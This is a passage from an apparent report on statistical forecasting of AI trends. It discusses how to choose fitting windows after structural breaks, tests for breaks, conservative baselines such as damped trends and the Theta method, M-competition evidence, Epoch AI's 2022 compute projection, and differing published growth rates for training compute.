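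Choosing the best window instead of discarding all the old data cuts the squared error in the rate by a fraction *K*²/(4*d*²*n*). Three years after a change from 3x to 4x, that is 36%, but the typical error of a three-year forecast falls by only about 10%, because future shocks add error that the choice of window can't reduce. Pesaran and colleagues also find that the best window improves little on using only the data from after the break. They calculate the squared error of one-step forecasts for a series of 100 observations with a break five observations before the end. If the break is half the size of the noise, using only the data from after the break reduces the squared error by 3% compared with using the whole series, and the best window reduces it by 6%. If the break is as large as the noise, the reductions are 37% and 38%.

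The noise can also change at a break. Pesaran and Timmermann found that more of the old data is worth keeping if it is less noisy than the new data, and less is worth keeping if it is noisier.

Many forecasters consider only two options, the whole record or the years since the break. Comparing the two errors shows that the recent years alone are better when

$$d>K\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{v}}$$

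The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the old and new average growth rates. With *K* = 0.6, nine old years and three new ones, it is 0.4, or a factor of 1.5 a year. So if growth changes from 2x to just over 3x a year, fitting the whole record is already worse than fitting only the last three years. A conventional significance test requires an estimated difference of about two standard errors, so a forecaster who waits for significance will often keep old data for too long.

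However, all these formulas require the forecaster to know *d*. With *K* = 0.6 and three years of data since the break, the standard error of the new rate alone is 0.35, while a change from 3x to 4x is only 0.29. The old data are most useful soon after a small break, when the size of the break is hardest to measure. In simulations by Pesaran and Timmermann, forecasters who estimated the break and then calculated the best window generally did slightly worse than those who estimated its date and discarded all earlier data.

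### Why the horizon drops out

The formula for *v* doesn't contain the forecast horizon because, in the expected squared error of a forecast *T* years ahead, the factor *T*² multiplies the bias and variance of the rate equally, and the future shocks don't depend on the window. The best number of earlier years to include is therefore the same for a one-year forecast as for a twenty-year forecast. This contradicts the demographers' rule that the data should cover as many years as the forecast.

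The result depends on the new growth rate lasting for the whole forecast. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no further break occurs. They note that if one could, the best forecast has to account for the distribution the next rate will come from. A longer window can then be better for a longer horizon.

For example, suppose that growth is now 4x a year but has averaged 2x over many past regimes. Each year, the current regime has a 10% chance of ending, after which growth averages 2x. On average, the current regime will cover 86% of a two-year forecast period and 59% of a ten-year one. The expected growth rate, averaged on the log scale, is therefore 3.6x a year over two years and 3.0x over ten. The forecaster can learn the 2x average only from a long record, so old data become more valuable as the horizon lengthens.

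If the next rate is as likely to be above 4x as below it, the average of past regimes is irrelevant and the expected log growth rate stays at 4x for every horizon. The range still has to widen because the growth rate may change. A longer horizon therefore justifies a longer window only if growth rates tend to return to an average, and a series with one break contains almost no evidence about whether they do.

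When the growth rate has changed more than once, the order of the rates also matters. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that early data are less useful if the rate moved in the same direction at each break, but may be more useful than later data if the rate has returned to an earlier value. Pesaran and colleagues found that observations from the latest regime should not always get the most weight each. If growth was faster than it is now in one earlier regime and slower in another, the biases from the two can partly cancel.

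### Testing for a break

If forecasters know the date of a possible break in advance, they can compare the growth rates before and after it with an ordinary significance test. Usually they don't know the date. For that case, the survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes the standard approach, which is to calculate the test statistic for every candidate date and take the largest. Quandt proposed this in 1960, and Andrews gave it a general treatment in 1993.

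Searching many dates for a change in growth rate requires a higher significance threshold, because the largest of many statistics is often large by chance. For a single growth rate in a long series, a difference of 1.96 standard errors is significant at the 5% level if the forecaster fixed the date beforehand. If the forecaster searched the middle 70% of the series for the biggest difference, the threshold is about 2.9 standard errors.

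The clearest split in the invented series comes after the fifth yearly change, with an average of 1.2 doublings a year before it and 2.5 after. An ordinary *t*-test at that date gives a *p*-value of about 3%. But of the 105 distinct ways to order the seven changes, 22 (21%) have a split at some date that is at least as clear. If a forecaster found the break by looking at the chart, it is therefore much weaker evidence of a change in the growth rate than the *t*-test suggests.

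Information criteria have a similar weakness. The Schwarz criterion, for example, gives a model a lower, better score for fitting the data closely and raises the score for each parameter. The invented series scores −2.5 with a constant growth rate and −5.9 with a break, even when the break date counts as a parameter. The break therefore gets the better score, although a random ordering would often produce one as clear.

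Choosing the window after seeing the data also biases the growth rate. Suppose growth is constant, *K* is 0.6, and a forecaster fits both the last three years and the last six, then uses the faster rate because they assume growth has accelerated. On average the chosen rate will be too high by a factor of 1.10 a year, which compounds to 1.6 over five years. The usual interval includes neither this bias nor the uncertainty about when the growth rate changed.

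The date of a real break may still be uncertain. Casini and Perron explain that only the data near the break help to locate it, so extending the record by decades adds little. The most common confidence intervals for break dates are too narrow when breaks are small. A more reliable method produces wider intervals, and in some models they cover the whole sample even when the break is very large.

Tests also exclude dates near the ends of the series, where one side would contain too few observations. For example, if each side must contain at least 10% of a 15-year record, the test cannot find a break in the last 18 months, which is often the period forecasters most want to know about.

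The usual theory for testing whether a fitted line bends assumes that the errors around the line don't include permanent shocks. If the series is a random walk, whose shocks are permanent, a line with a bend will often fit it much better than a straight one even if its average growth never changed. When a series looks like a random walk, it is safer to test for a shift in its average yearly change. Forecasters who look for several bends should estimate them together because, according to Casini and Perron, finding breaks one at a time works for many models but fails for breaks in a linear trend.

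### Forecasting without a break date

Because breaks are hard to date, some methods reduce the influence of old data without choosing a cut-off. Exponential discounting multiplies the weight of each yearly change by a constant γ, less than 1, for every year of age. It suits a growth rate that drifts a little every year. Pesaran and colleagues show that in a long series the best constant is

$$\gamma = 1+\frac{\delta^2}{2}-\delta\sqrt{1+\frac{\delta^2}{4}}$$

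where δ is the typical yearly drift in the growth rate divided by the typical yearly shock. With *K* = 0.6 and a drift of 0.1 a year, γ is 0.85, so the weight of a yearly change halves about every four years. The resulting estimate has about as much sampling error as a plain average over 12 years. With a drift of 0.3, the weight halves every 1.4 years. The size of the drift is as hard to estimate as the size of a break, so the choice of γ can easily reintroduce the problem of choosing a window.

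Smooth discounting is less suitable after a single sharp break. Pesaran and colleagues show that all the years since such a break should share one weight, and all the earlier years should share a lower one. Each recent year should count 1 + *vd*²/*K*² times as much as each earlier year. Three years after a change from 3x to 4x, with *K* = 0.6 and ten earlier years, the ratio is 3.3. The ten earlier years still get half the total weight, and the squared error in the rate is half what it would be with the recent years alone.

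But calculating these weights also requires knowing the date and size of the break. Pesaran and colleagues therefore averaged the weights over all possible break dates. They tested the averaged weights on forecasts of economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009. The averaged weights improved on equal weights by more than any other method they tried, while forecasts based on estimated break dates did poorly.

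Forecasters can also average the forecasts from several windows that all end today. For the invented series, the last 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 yearly changes average 2.0, 2.0, 1.8, 1.67 and 1.57 doublings a year. The mean of these five rates is 1.81, or growth of 3.5x a year. The latest yearly change appears in every window and gets 22% of the weight, while the earliest gets 3%.

Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, calculated how well averaging forecasts from different estimation windows works for a random walk whose drift changes once. With 100 observations and a break as large as the noise ten observations before the end, averaging reduces the squared error of a one-step forecast from 1.82 to 1.51 times the noise variance. If there is no break, averaging increases the squared error by less than 1%. In their simulations, averaging also gave better forecasts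 than estimating the break date and discarding the earlier data, unless the break was about as large as the noise or larger.

In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, averaging over windows also did better when breaks were small. After a small break three quarters of the way through 100 observations, averaging reduced the squared error by 21% compared with using all the data, while estimating the break date and discarding the earlier data reduced it by 14%. After a large break, averaging reduced the error by 44% and discarding the earlier data reduced it by 60%, because an average that always includes some long windows cannot fully adapt to a large change.

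On real data the gains can be small. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on stock-index futures in 20 markets. Averaging over windows gave a typical error about 3% lower than using only the data since the last estimated break, a statistically significant improvement in 8 or 9 markets, depending on the version. But a single window containing all the data did almost as well, and averaging was not significantly better than it in any market.

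Forecasters can also choose the window by past performance. The simplest method is cross-validation, in which they set aside the latest observations, forecast them from windows of different lengths, and keep the length that worked best. Pesaran and Timmermann set aside a quarter of the data, which in an AI series with 12 yearly changes would leave three outcomes on which to base the choice. A window that forecasts one year ahead accurately may also be a bad choice for forecasting ten years ahead.

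Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, use a more elaborate method to find the longest window that is consistent with recent data. For each candidate window, they check whether its estimate fits the data in every shorter window nearly as well as that window's own estimate does. They repeatedly resample the shorter window's data to estimate how large a gap in fit chance alone could produce, and reject the candidate if the actual gap is larger. The method often, but not always, gave better forecasts than fixed windows. They built it for daily financial losses, for which regulators require at least 250 observations, but yearly AI data offer perhaps 15.

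*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) gives a method for choosing the window when a relationship changes smoothly. The method first uses a long window to estimate how the relationship has been changing and its current state. It then chooses the shorter window whose forecast is closest to the one implied by that estimate. The evidence comes from simulations, and a sudden break would violate the assumption of smooth change.

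### The case for using only recent years

An argument for fitting only recent data needs three premises: the growth rate changed, the new rate will last through the forecast period, and the recent window is long enough to measure it. Forecasters often defend only the first premise.

The main objection to a claim that growth changed is that chance, a single jump in level or a change in which models the data include can look the same. Searching for the most striking date makes this mistake more likely. The claim is stronger if the date matches a separate event, such as a new technology or a change in how developers spend money, provided the forecaster didn't pick the event after noticing the bend. For example, the shorter doubling time for 2024 models suggests that growth in METR's time horizon sped up that year. An explanation that also predicted the date would be more convincing than a better-fitting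 line.

Whether the change will last depends on its cause, which is hard to infer from data after the break. The Bank of England has faced this question about inflation. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (Pesaran and Smith, 2024) recounts a parliamentary hearing in May 2023 at which the committee's chair asked why the Bank, which is over 300 years old, looked at only the last 30 years when judging inflation risks. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, answered that the policy regime had been different in those years because the Bank had been targeting inflation.

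That is a good reason to exclude older data, because the cause was still in place. But as Pesaran and Smith note, the 30 years up to 2019 had also been free of large shocks such as the pandemic and the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022 the Bank forecast inflation of 5.5% for early 2023, but it turned out to be 10.2%. Other central banks made similar errors, and a longer window might not have prevented this one. Still, the example shows that a recent period can differ from the past in several ways, only some of which will last.

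Even if the new rate lasts, a short window may measure it poorly. With three years of data and *K* = 0.6, the typical error in the rate is a factor of 1.4 a year, which alone compounds to a factor of 5.7 over five years. As with constant growth, this error justifies a wider range but not a lower central growth rate. If the change was small, the error also justifies using some data from before the change.

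A large change in the growth rate is easier to distinguish from chance than a small one, and it makes the old data less useful for estimating the current rate. If growth went from 2x to 8x a year for a known reason, a forecaster looking two years ahead should fit only the recent years. If it went from 3x to 4x, three years of recent data would be too few to confirm the change or measure the new rate well, so averaging over several windows would be better. For a forecast ten years ahead, the main uncertainty in both cases is whether the new rate will last.

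## Conservative baselines

Forecasters who doubt that a growth rate will last can compare their forecast with a baseline, a simple rule that needs little data and few assumptions. The usual baselines in time-series forecasting are cautious and project growth no faster than the current rate, often much slower. Each reflects a different guess about how long current growth will last, and switching baselines can change a forecast more than changing the fitting window.

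### Five baselines and the growth they imply

Let *y* be the logarithm of the quantity, *n* the last year of data, *b* the current yearly change in *y*, and *T* the forecast horizon in years.

A no-change forecast repeats the last observation, so its growth rate is 1x a year at every horizon. A random walk with drift forecasts *y*ₙ + *bT*, so it keeps the current growth rate at every horizon.

The damped trend lies between them. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, took a standard method for extending a trend and added a factor φ, usually between 0 and 1, that shrinks the growth in each future period:

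$$\hat y_{n+T} = y_n + b\left(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^T\right)$$

Dividing the total growth by *T* gives the average yearly log growth:

$$b\,\frac{\phi\,(1-\phi^T)}{T\,(1-\phi)}$$

With φ = 0.9, log growth is 90% of the current rate in the first year, 81% in the second, and so on. It averages 74% of the current rate over five years and 59% over ten, so a forecaster who damps the trend has to state a separate central growth rate for each horizon. Over any horizon, total log growth stays below what the current rate would produce in φ/(1 − φ) years, or nine years here.

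Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, gives that ratio another interpretation. He treats a series as a string of segments, each with a constant trend, and shows that φ/(1 − φ) is the average number of periods before the trend changes. The average is nine periods at φ = 0.9 and one at φ = 0.5. He thinks it foolish to extend any trend in the latter case. With annual data and φ = 0.9, a damped trend is the right average forecast on the log scale if current growth has a 10% chance of ending each year and growth afterwards averages zero.

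The damping factor φ applies per period, so a value estimated from monthly data can't be used for yearly data without conversion. A monthly φ of 0.9 is equivalent to a yearly φ of 0.28.

The Theta method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos introduced in 2000, starts by fitting a least-squares line to the whole series. Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2015), in *The Optimised Theta Method*, set out the remaining steps:

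1. Make a second series by doubling each point's distance from the line, which exaggerates short-term movements. The average of this series and the line is the original data.
2. Extend the line at its own slope.
3. Forecast the exaggerated series by simple exponential smoothing, which takes a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on the latest, and repeats it for every future period.
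4. Average the two forecasts.

Since one forecast rises at the slope of the line and the other is flat, their average rises at half the slope. Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, showed that the procedure is equivalent to exponential smoothing with a constant drift. If the smoothing puts all its weight on the last value, the forecast is *y*ₙ + *bT*/2, where *b* is now the fitted slope. On the log scale, halving the slope means taking the square root of the yearly growth factor. The method halves the slope however noisy the data are.

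Finally, growth can revert to a long-run rate, written here with a bar, instead of to zero:

$$\hat y_{n+T} = y_n + \bar b\,T + (b-\bar b)\left(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^T\right)$$

For computing, a natural long-run rate is Moore's law, the observation that computer performance doubles roughly every two years. The table uses a 20-month doubling, or 1.5x a year. It applies all five baselines to a series that now grows 4.5x a year. Damping and reversion both use φ = 0.9, and Theta uses 4.5x as its fitted slope.

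| Baseline | Growth rate over 5 years | Total growth | Growth rate over 10 years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1x a year | 1x | 1x a year | 1x |
| Theta | 2.1x a year | 43x | 2.1x a year | 1,850x |
| Damped trend | 3.0x a year | 260x | 2.4x a year | 6,700x |
| Reversion to 1.5x a year | 3.4x a year | 440x | 2.9x a year | 38,000x |
| Random walk with drift | 4.5x a year | 1,850x | 4.5x a year | 3.4 million x |

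If growth continues at 4.5x a year, the damped forecast will be too low by a factor of 7 after five years and about 500 after ten.

Damping also makes the choice of window matter less, because it shrinks the fitted rates and therefore the difference between them. In the invented series, the forecasts from the long and short windows differed by a factor of 16 after eight years. With φ = 0.9 they would differ by a factor of 5.9, and with Theta by a factor of 4. The damped forecasts agree more closely but aren't necessarily more accurate. No-change forecasts don't depend on the window.

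### The M-competitions

Much of the evidence for damping comes from the M-competitions, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues withheld the latest values of many series and compared how well different methods forecast them. The first, published in 1982, had 1,001 series, of which 617 were monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly. Nearly all recorded company sales, industry sales, macroeconomic quantities or population. The forecasts reached 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years ahead.

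Gardner and McKenzie reran the competition with a linear trend and with their damped version of it. The table gives the absolute error as a percentage of the outcome. A step is one month, quarter or year, depending on the series.

| Steps ahead | Mean error, linear | Mean error, damped | Median error, linear | Median error, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
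| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| All horizons | 18.1% | 16.2% | 8.8% | 8.4% |

Damping reduced the mean error by about 10% overall and the median error by about 5%. Most of the gain came from horizons where a linear trend sometimes overshot badly. The choice of initial level and trend seems minor, but it made more difference than damping. Makridakis's version of the linear method had a mean error of 22.9%, and Gardner and McKenzie reduced it to 18.1% just by changing how they set those initial values.

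Damping hardly helped on the yearly series, which are the most relevant to AI. Most of the 20 yearly series in a smaller sample of 111 had a strong trend. The fitting procedure set φ below 1 for only about a fifth of the 20, and average accuracy was about the same with and without the option to damp. Trends in the monthly and quarterly series were much more erratic, and the procedure damped them more than 70% of the time. FORSYS, a commercial system that damped the trend in every series, made some extremely large errors. Its long-range forecasts fell well below the data when a series had a strong trend.

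The third competition, M3, gave cautious methods more support. It used 3,003 series, 645 of them yearly, according to the International Institute of Forecasters. The Theta method beat the other entrants, including a damped trend. Gardner calls the result peculiar because Hyndman and Billah showed that Theta is equivalent to smoothing with half the fitted slope. In a later study of telecommunications data, Theta did much worse than the damped trend. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted damped trends to the M3 series, 84% were damped to some degree, and about half of those had hardly any trend left in the forecast. About 12% of all the series kept their full trend.

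The fourth competition extended the tests to 100,000 series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Its benchmark averaged three exponential-smoothing forecasts, one with no trend, one with a linear trend and one with a damped trend. Averaging the equivalent forecasts on a log scale for the series growing 4.5x a year, with φ = 0.9, would give growth of 2.4x a year over five years.

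### The Golden Rule

In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) propose a general principle, "be conservative", with a checklist of 28 guidelines. They found 105 papers that compared forecasts made with and without one of the guidelines, and 102 supported the guidelines. In a reply to critics, *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), they estimate that violating a single guideline raises forecast error by 44%.

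That figure averages over guidelines on everything from expert panels to seasonal adjustment. The evidence about extending trends is much thinner:

| Guideline | Papers that measured the effect | Average error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Use the longest series of valid and relevant data | 0 | – |
| Modify the trend if the series is variable or unstable | 8 | 12% |
| Modify the trend if it conflicts with causal forces | 1 | 31% |
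| Modify the trend if the forecast horizon is longer than the series | 1 | 43% |
| Modify a short-term trend if its direction conflicts with the long-term one | 0 | – |

The 12% figure for unstable series is the best supported, although an earlier review by Armstrong put the gain at only about 4.6%. Its support also overlaps with the evidence above, because several of the eight papers analyse the M-competitions.

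The guideline on horizons longer than the series, which applies when the horizon ratio is below 1, recommends damping the trend towards zero or averaging it with trends from similar series. But the 43% comes from a study of new pharmaceutical products, in which forecasters had 13 weeks of sales and borrowed growth rates from earlier products. The study supports using analogies but doesn't test damping. Gardner thinks the guideline is too cautious. He forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem. Mergers and rule changes have often left him with a relevant history shorter than the horizon he needs, but with strong reasons to expect growth throughout that horizon.

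Armstrong and colleagues argue for fitting to the longest series, but they report no measured gain in accuracy from doing so. Their argument is that a forecaster who is free to choose the starting date can influence the result, deliberately or not, and using the longest series removes that freedom. They cite a study of birth rates in which 5 years of data led to a forecast of rising fertility and 30 years to a forecast of falling fertility. This argument doesn't show that the longest series gives the most accurate forecast, and the condition that data be "valid and relevant" still allows a forecaster to exclude years before a structural break.

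Their review also contains no measured test of reversion to a long-run trend. Gardner knows of no evidence for it and points out that every lasting change first looks like a short-term departure. When a product's sales stop growing, for example, pulling the forecast back towards the long-run trend makes it too high.

Armstrong and colleagues first defined conservatism as forecasting less change when uncertain, but dropped that definition because the evidence sometimes supports a large change. Their final definition requires forecasts to agree with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. Moore's law is their example of a trend that forecasters shouldn't damp without strong evidence that its causes have changed.

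Training compute fits this exception only in part. Hardware improvement has a long record, but developers can't indefinitely increase their spending much faster than the economy grows. Armstrong and colleagues recommend forecasting such components separately. Epoch AI's breakdown, given earlier, attributes 1.41x a year of compute growth to faster hardware and about 2.6x to more hardware and longer training. Damping only the second component by a factor of 0.9 a year produces a version of the reversion baseline in which growth falls towards the hardware rate, a long-run rate supported by that record. Average growth over ten years is then 2.5x a year, compared with 2.1x if both components are damped.

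In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) accept the main ideas but reject automatic use of the checklist, because no extrapolation method suits every series.

### Why the evidence may not carry over to AI

Most of the M-competition series were business and economic data with horizons of 18 months or two years, and none of the results above separates out series that grew several-fold each year. Halving a growth rate of 4% a year lowers a five-year forecast by 9%, while halving a rate of 4.5x a year on the log scale lowers it by a factor of 43. A rule that slightly improves sales forecasts could therefore make forecasts of AI compute far too low.

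Gardner and McKenzie also fitted trends to the values themselves, not their logarithms, so even their undamped forecasts added a constant amount each period. Suppose a quantity has just grown from 1 to 4.5 in a year. A linear trend adds 3.5 a year and reaches 22 after five more years, an average growth of only 1.4x a year. Their model allows exponential growth if φ is greater than 1, but they considered this "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting and limited φ to 1 or less. Their results show that damping a linear trend often helps, but not how much to damp an exponential one.

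Percentage errors also favour low forecasts. If a quantity grows 16-fold, a forecast of 4-fold growth is off by 75% of the outcome and a forecast of 64-fold growth is off by 300%, although both are wrong by a factor of four. This asymmetry is minor when errors are around 10%, but errors in forecasts of AI trends can be several-fold, so a forecaster who chose φ to minimise percentage error would damp the trend too much.

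There is some evidence that technology forecasts run high. Gardner cites Stephen Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* (1989), which reviewed three decades of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets and found that most were too optimistic. The largest errors came from forecasts that assumed accelerating growth. But published market forecasts are often based more on enthusiasm than on data, and sales of a new product have an obvious ceiling. Mechanical extrapolations of technology costs did much better. Farmer and Lafond found that progress fell only slightly short of them at long horizons. If damping of 10% a year were generally right for such technologies, progress over ten years should have averaged about 40% less than forecast on the log scale, a much larger shortfall than they found.

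φ is also difficult to estimate for an AI series. Gardner and McKenzie chose the value that minimised errors one step ahead. With a dozen yearly values of fast, noisy growth, that method would hardly distinguish φ = 0.9 from φ = 1, yet the two forecasts differ by a factor of 500 after ten years. The damping factor for a long AI forecast therefore comes in practice from judgement about what might slow growth.

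### Epoch AI's 2022 projection

In 2022, Epoch AI used a reversion baseline to project the compute of the largest training run as far as 2080. The data came from its *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which covers more than a hundred notable models since the 1950s. Compute had doubled about every 6 months since 2010 (4x a year) and about every 20 months before that (1.5x a year), roughly in line with Moore's law. Epoch AI thought the fast trend couldn't last because spending would outgrow the economy, so its projection moves gradually from the fast rate to the slow one.

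The timing depends on an assumed reversion date. Epoch AI considered three scenarios for how quickly computation would get cheaper, under which developers could sustain the fast trend for about another 8, 12 or 18 years. It gave them weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. At time *t*, the growth rate is a weighted geometric mean of the two log growth rates:

$$g^* = g_{\text{fast}}^{\,w}\; g_{\text{slow}}^{\,1-w}, \qquad w = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-2022)^2}{2\,(r-2022)^2}\right)$$

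Here *r* is the reversion date. In 2022 the exponent is zero and the fast rate has all the weight. When *t* reaches *r*, the exponent is −½ and the weight is 0.61, although the text gives it as one half. The weight reaches one half when the time since 2022 is 18% longer than that, which is in 2031 for a reversion date of 2030. Growth at the reversion date is therefore about 2.4x a year, rather than the 2.1x that a weight of one half would give.

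Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths with different growth rates and reversion dates. The median path grows 3.6x a year from 2025 to 2030, 2.4x a year in the 2030s and 1.9x a year in the 2040s.

For 2025, the median is 10^25.9 FLOP, or 8 × 10²⁵, with an interval from 10^25.3 to 10^26.1. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times the median and more than three times the upper limit.

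Part of the gap comes from the dates being compared. If the projection refers to the start of 2025, growth of 4x a year doubles the median to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July, leaving a gap of a factor of three. The projection's score also depends on whether a new model has just set a record. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the median would have looked about right in January but too low within weeks.

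The remaining error could come from a low starting level or a low growth rate. Epoch AI doesn't state the starting level, but moving the 2025 median backwards and forwards at 4x a year gives an approximate path to compare with three record-setting models:

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Projected FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 |
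| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 |

An error in the rate would make the ratio grow with time. It stays near three, so the projection had about the right growth rate but too low a level, at least for models at the time they set a record. If the 2025 figure refers to the middle of the year, the ratios are all about six and the conclusion is the same. The comparison covers only three models, and their compute estimates are uncertain, so the rate could still be modestly wrong.

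The interval missed Grok 4 partly because Epoch AI varied the growth rates and the reversion date but started every simulated path from the same level in 2022. The starting level turned out to be the larger source of error.

The outcome provides almost no evidence about reversion. With a reversion date of 2030, the fast rate still has 93% of the weight in 2025, and the slowdown until then lowers the projection by only about a tenth. The slowdown matters much more in later years. Epoch AI compared its projection with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI, whose median is about 10^34.4 FLOP. The projection reaches that level in August 2046, while constant growth of 4x a year from the projection's 2025 median would reach it in early 2039.

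Of the five baselines, those that assume the least slowdown would have come closest to the estimate for Grok 4 over this short period. Starting from GPT-4 with growth of 4x a year, a random walk with drift gives 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which matches the estimate. Reversion with φ = 0.9 gives 3.5 × 10²⁶, a damped trend 3.0 × 10²⁶, Theta 1.0 × 10²⁶ and no change 0.2 × 10²⁶. This single test covers 28 months and starts and ends with record-setting models, so it is weak evidence about ten-year forecasts, where the case for a slowdown is stronger.

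### Two meanings of conservative

"Conservative" can mean assuming less change or guarding against whichever error would do more harm. In AI forecasting, these two meanings can favor opposite forecasts. One commentary on the Golden Rule, *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, warns that the term may cause misunderstandings.

Gardner developed the damped trend while working on inventory control for the US Navy, where forecasts of demand for spare parts had been too high and left excess stock. In a later test on a real inventory system, damping reduced the investment in stock by 7%, or $30 million, compared with a method that used no trend. Forecasts with an undamped linear trend consistently overestimated demand, so assuming less growth was usually more accurate and also avoided expensive excess stock.

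A planner who considers one kind of error worse than the other can calculate how far to depart from the median. If each unit of underestimation on the log scale does *c* times as much harm as a unit of overestimation, raising the planning figure slightly adds 1 unit of harm per unit raised when the outcome falls below it and prevents *c* units when the outcome falls above it. The expected harm added equals the expected harm prevented when the probability of an outcome below the figure is *c*/(1 + *c*). This gives the median if the errors are equally harmful and the 80th percentile if underestimation is four times as harmful.

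In the earlier case with yearly shocks of *K* = 0.6 and 5 years of data, a five-year forecast with median growth of 4.5x a year has a typical error of a factor of 6.7. The 80th percentile is then 4.9 times the median, which corresponds to growth of 6.2x a year. With 15 years of data it would be 5.8x. Planning for the 80th percentile therefore means assuming faster growth when the window is shorter, because the range is wider, whereas following the usual advice to damp the trend when data are short means assuming slower growth. After five years, the 6.2x rate and the damped trend give results that differ by a factor of 36.

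For safety planning, underestimating growth can be the worse error. If a developer or government expects a dangerous capability in six years and it arrives in three, the evaluations, security measures and rules may not be ready. Preparing too early wastes money and may restrict harmless systems, but there is usually time to adjust. For someone borrowing to build data centres, overestimating growth is the greater risk. If it costs them four times as much as underestimating it, the same calculation gives 3.3x a year.

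Safety planners have to judge how the harm from underestimating growth compares with the harm from overestimating it, and they shouldn't assume that underestimating is always worse. Restrictions that come too early can be hard to reverse, and repeated false alarms make later warnings less credible. That judgement should affect the plan, not the median forecast. If a forecaster reports 6.2x a year as the central growth rate out of caution, a reader who then adds a safety margin will count the same caution twice.

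## Training compute under different windows

Growth rates published since 2018 for the training compute of the largest models range from less than 1.5x to about 16x a year, even though many of the fitting windows overlap.

### OpenAI's five years of data

*AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 11.5x a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10x. The series began with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular. It ended in late 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used 300,000 times as much compute.

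The estimate rested on only 15 systems. OpenAI picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail. It either counted the arithmetic operations in training or multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. The two methods agreed closely for AlexNet, at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 or 3 of the true value. An error of a factor of 3 at one end of a five-year window changes the average growth rate by a factor of about 1.24, so with that error alone, growth would still be above 9x a year.

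OpenAI cautioned that past trends can't be used to predict how long a trend will last, but it gave reasons to expect several more years of this one. The hardware for the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if compute kept growing 11.5x a year, the cost of hardware for the largest run would rise 8.6x a year and reach $1 trillion in less than six years. This assumes a starting cost of $5 million, a 1.35x annual improvement in performance per dollar, and training runs that get no longer. Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

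Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed after 2017. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that keeping up with OpenAI's trend would have required an experiment with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. He estimated that the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 was more than two years.

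*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) compares AlexNet with one of the largest models of 2020 and finds a 600,000-fold increase in training compute. Growth between the two averaged about 5.6x a year, about half the 11.8x a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a window that ends two and a half years earlier.

### Two trends or one

Epoch AI's 2022 study covered about eight times as many models as OpenAI's. It found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months across all models since 2010, and every 5.7 months when the window started in 2012. But it also separated out 16 unusually large models, beginning with the first AlphaGo systems in late 2015. Compute in this group doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months, or 2.3x a year (95% interval 1.6x to 3.0x).

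To understand why OpenAI's rate was so much higher, Epoch AI refitted its own data over nearly the same window as OpenAI's and then over later years. The large-model figures start in September 2015.

| Fitting window | All models | Large models only |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 9.5x a year (31 models) | 16x a year (7 models) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 6.3x a year (62 models) | 2.6x a year (15 models) |
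| Whole period | 4.3x a year (93 models) | 2.2x a year (19 models) |

The first window nearly reproduces OpenAI's result, so the larger database explains little of the difference. Growth over the whole period is slower than in either part, which can happen because the lines fitted to the two parts don't meet. The first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the second begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, lower by a factor of 20. This drop lowers the slope of a single line fitted to the whole period.

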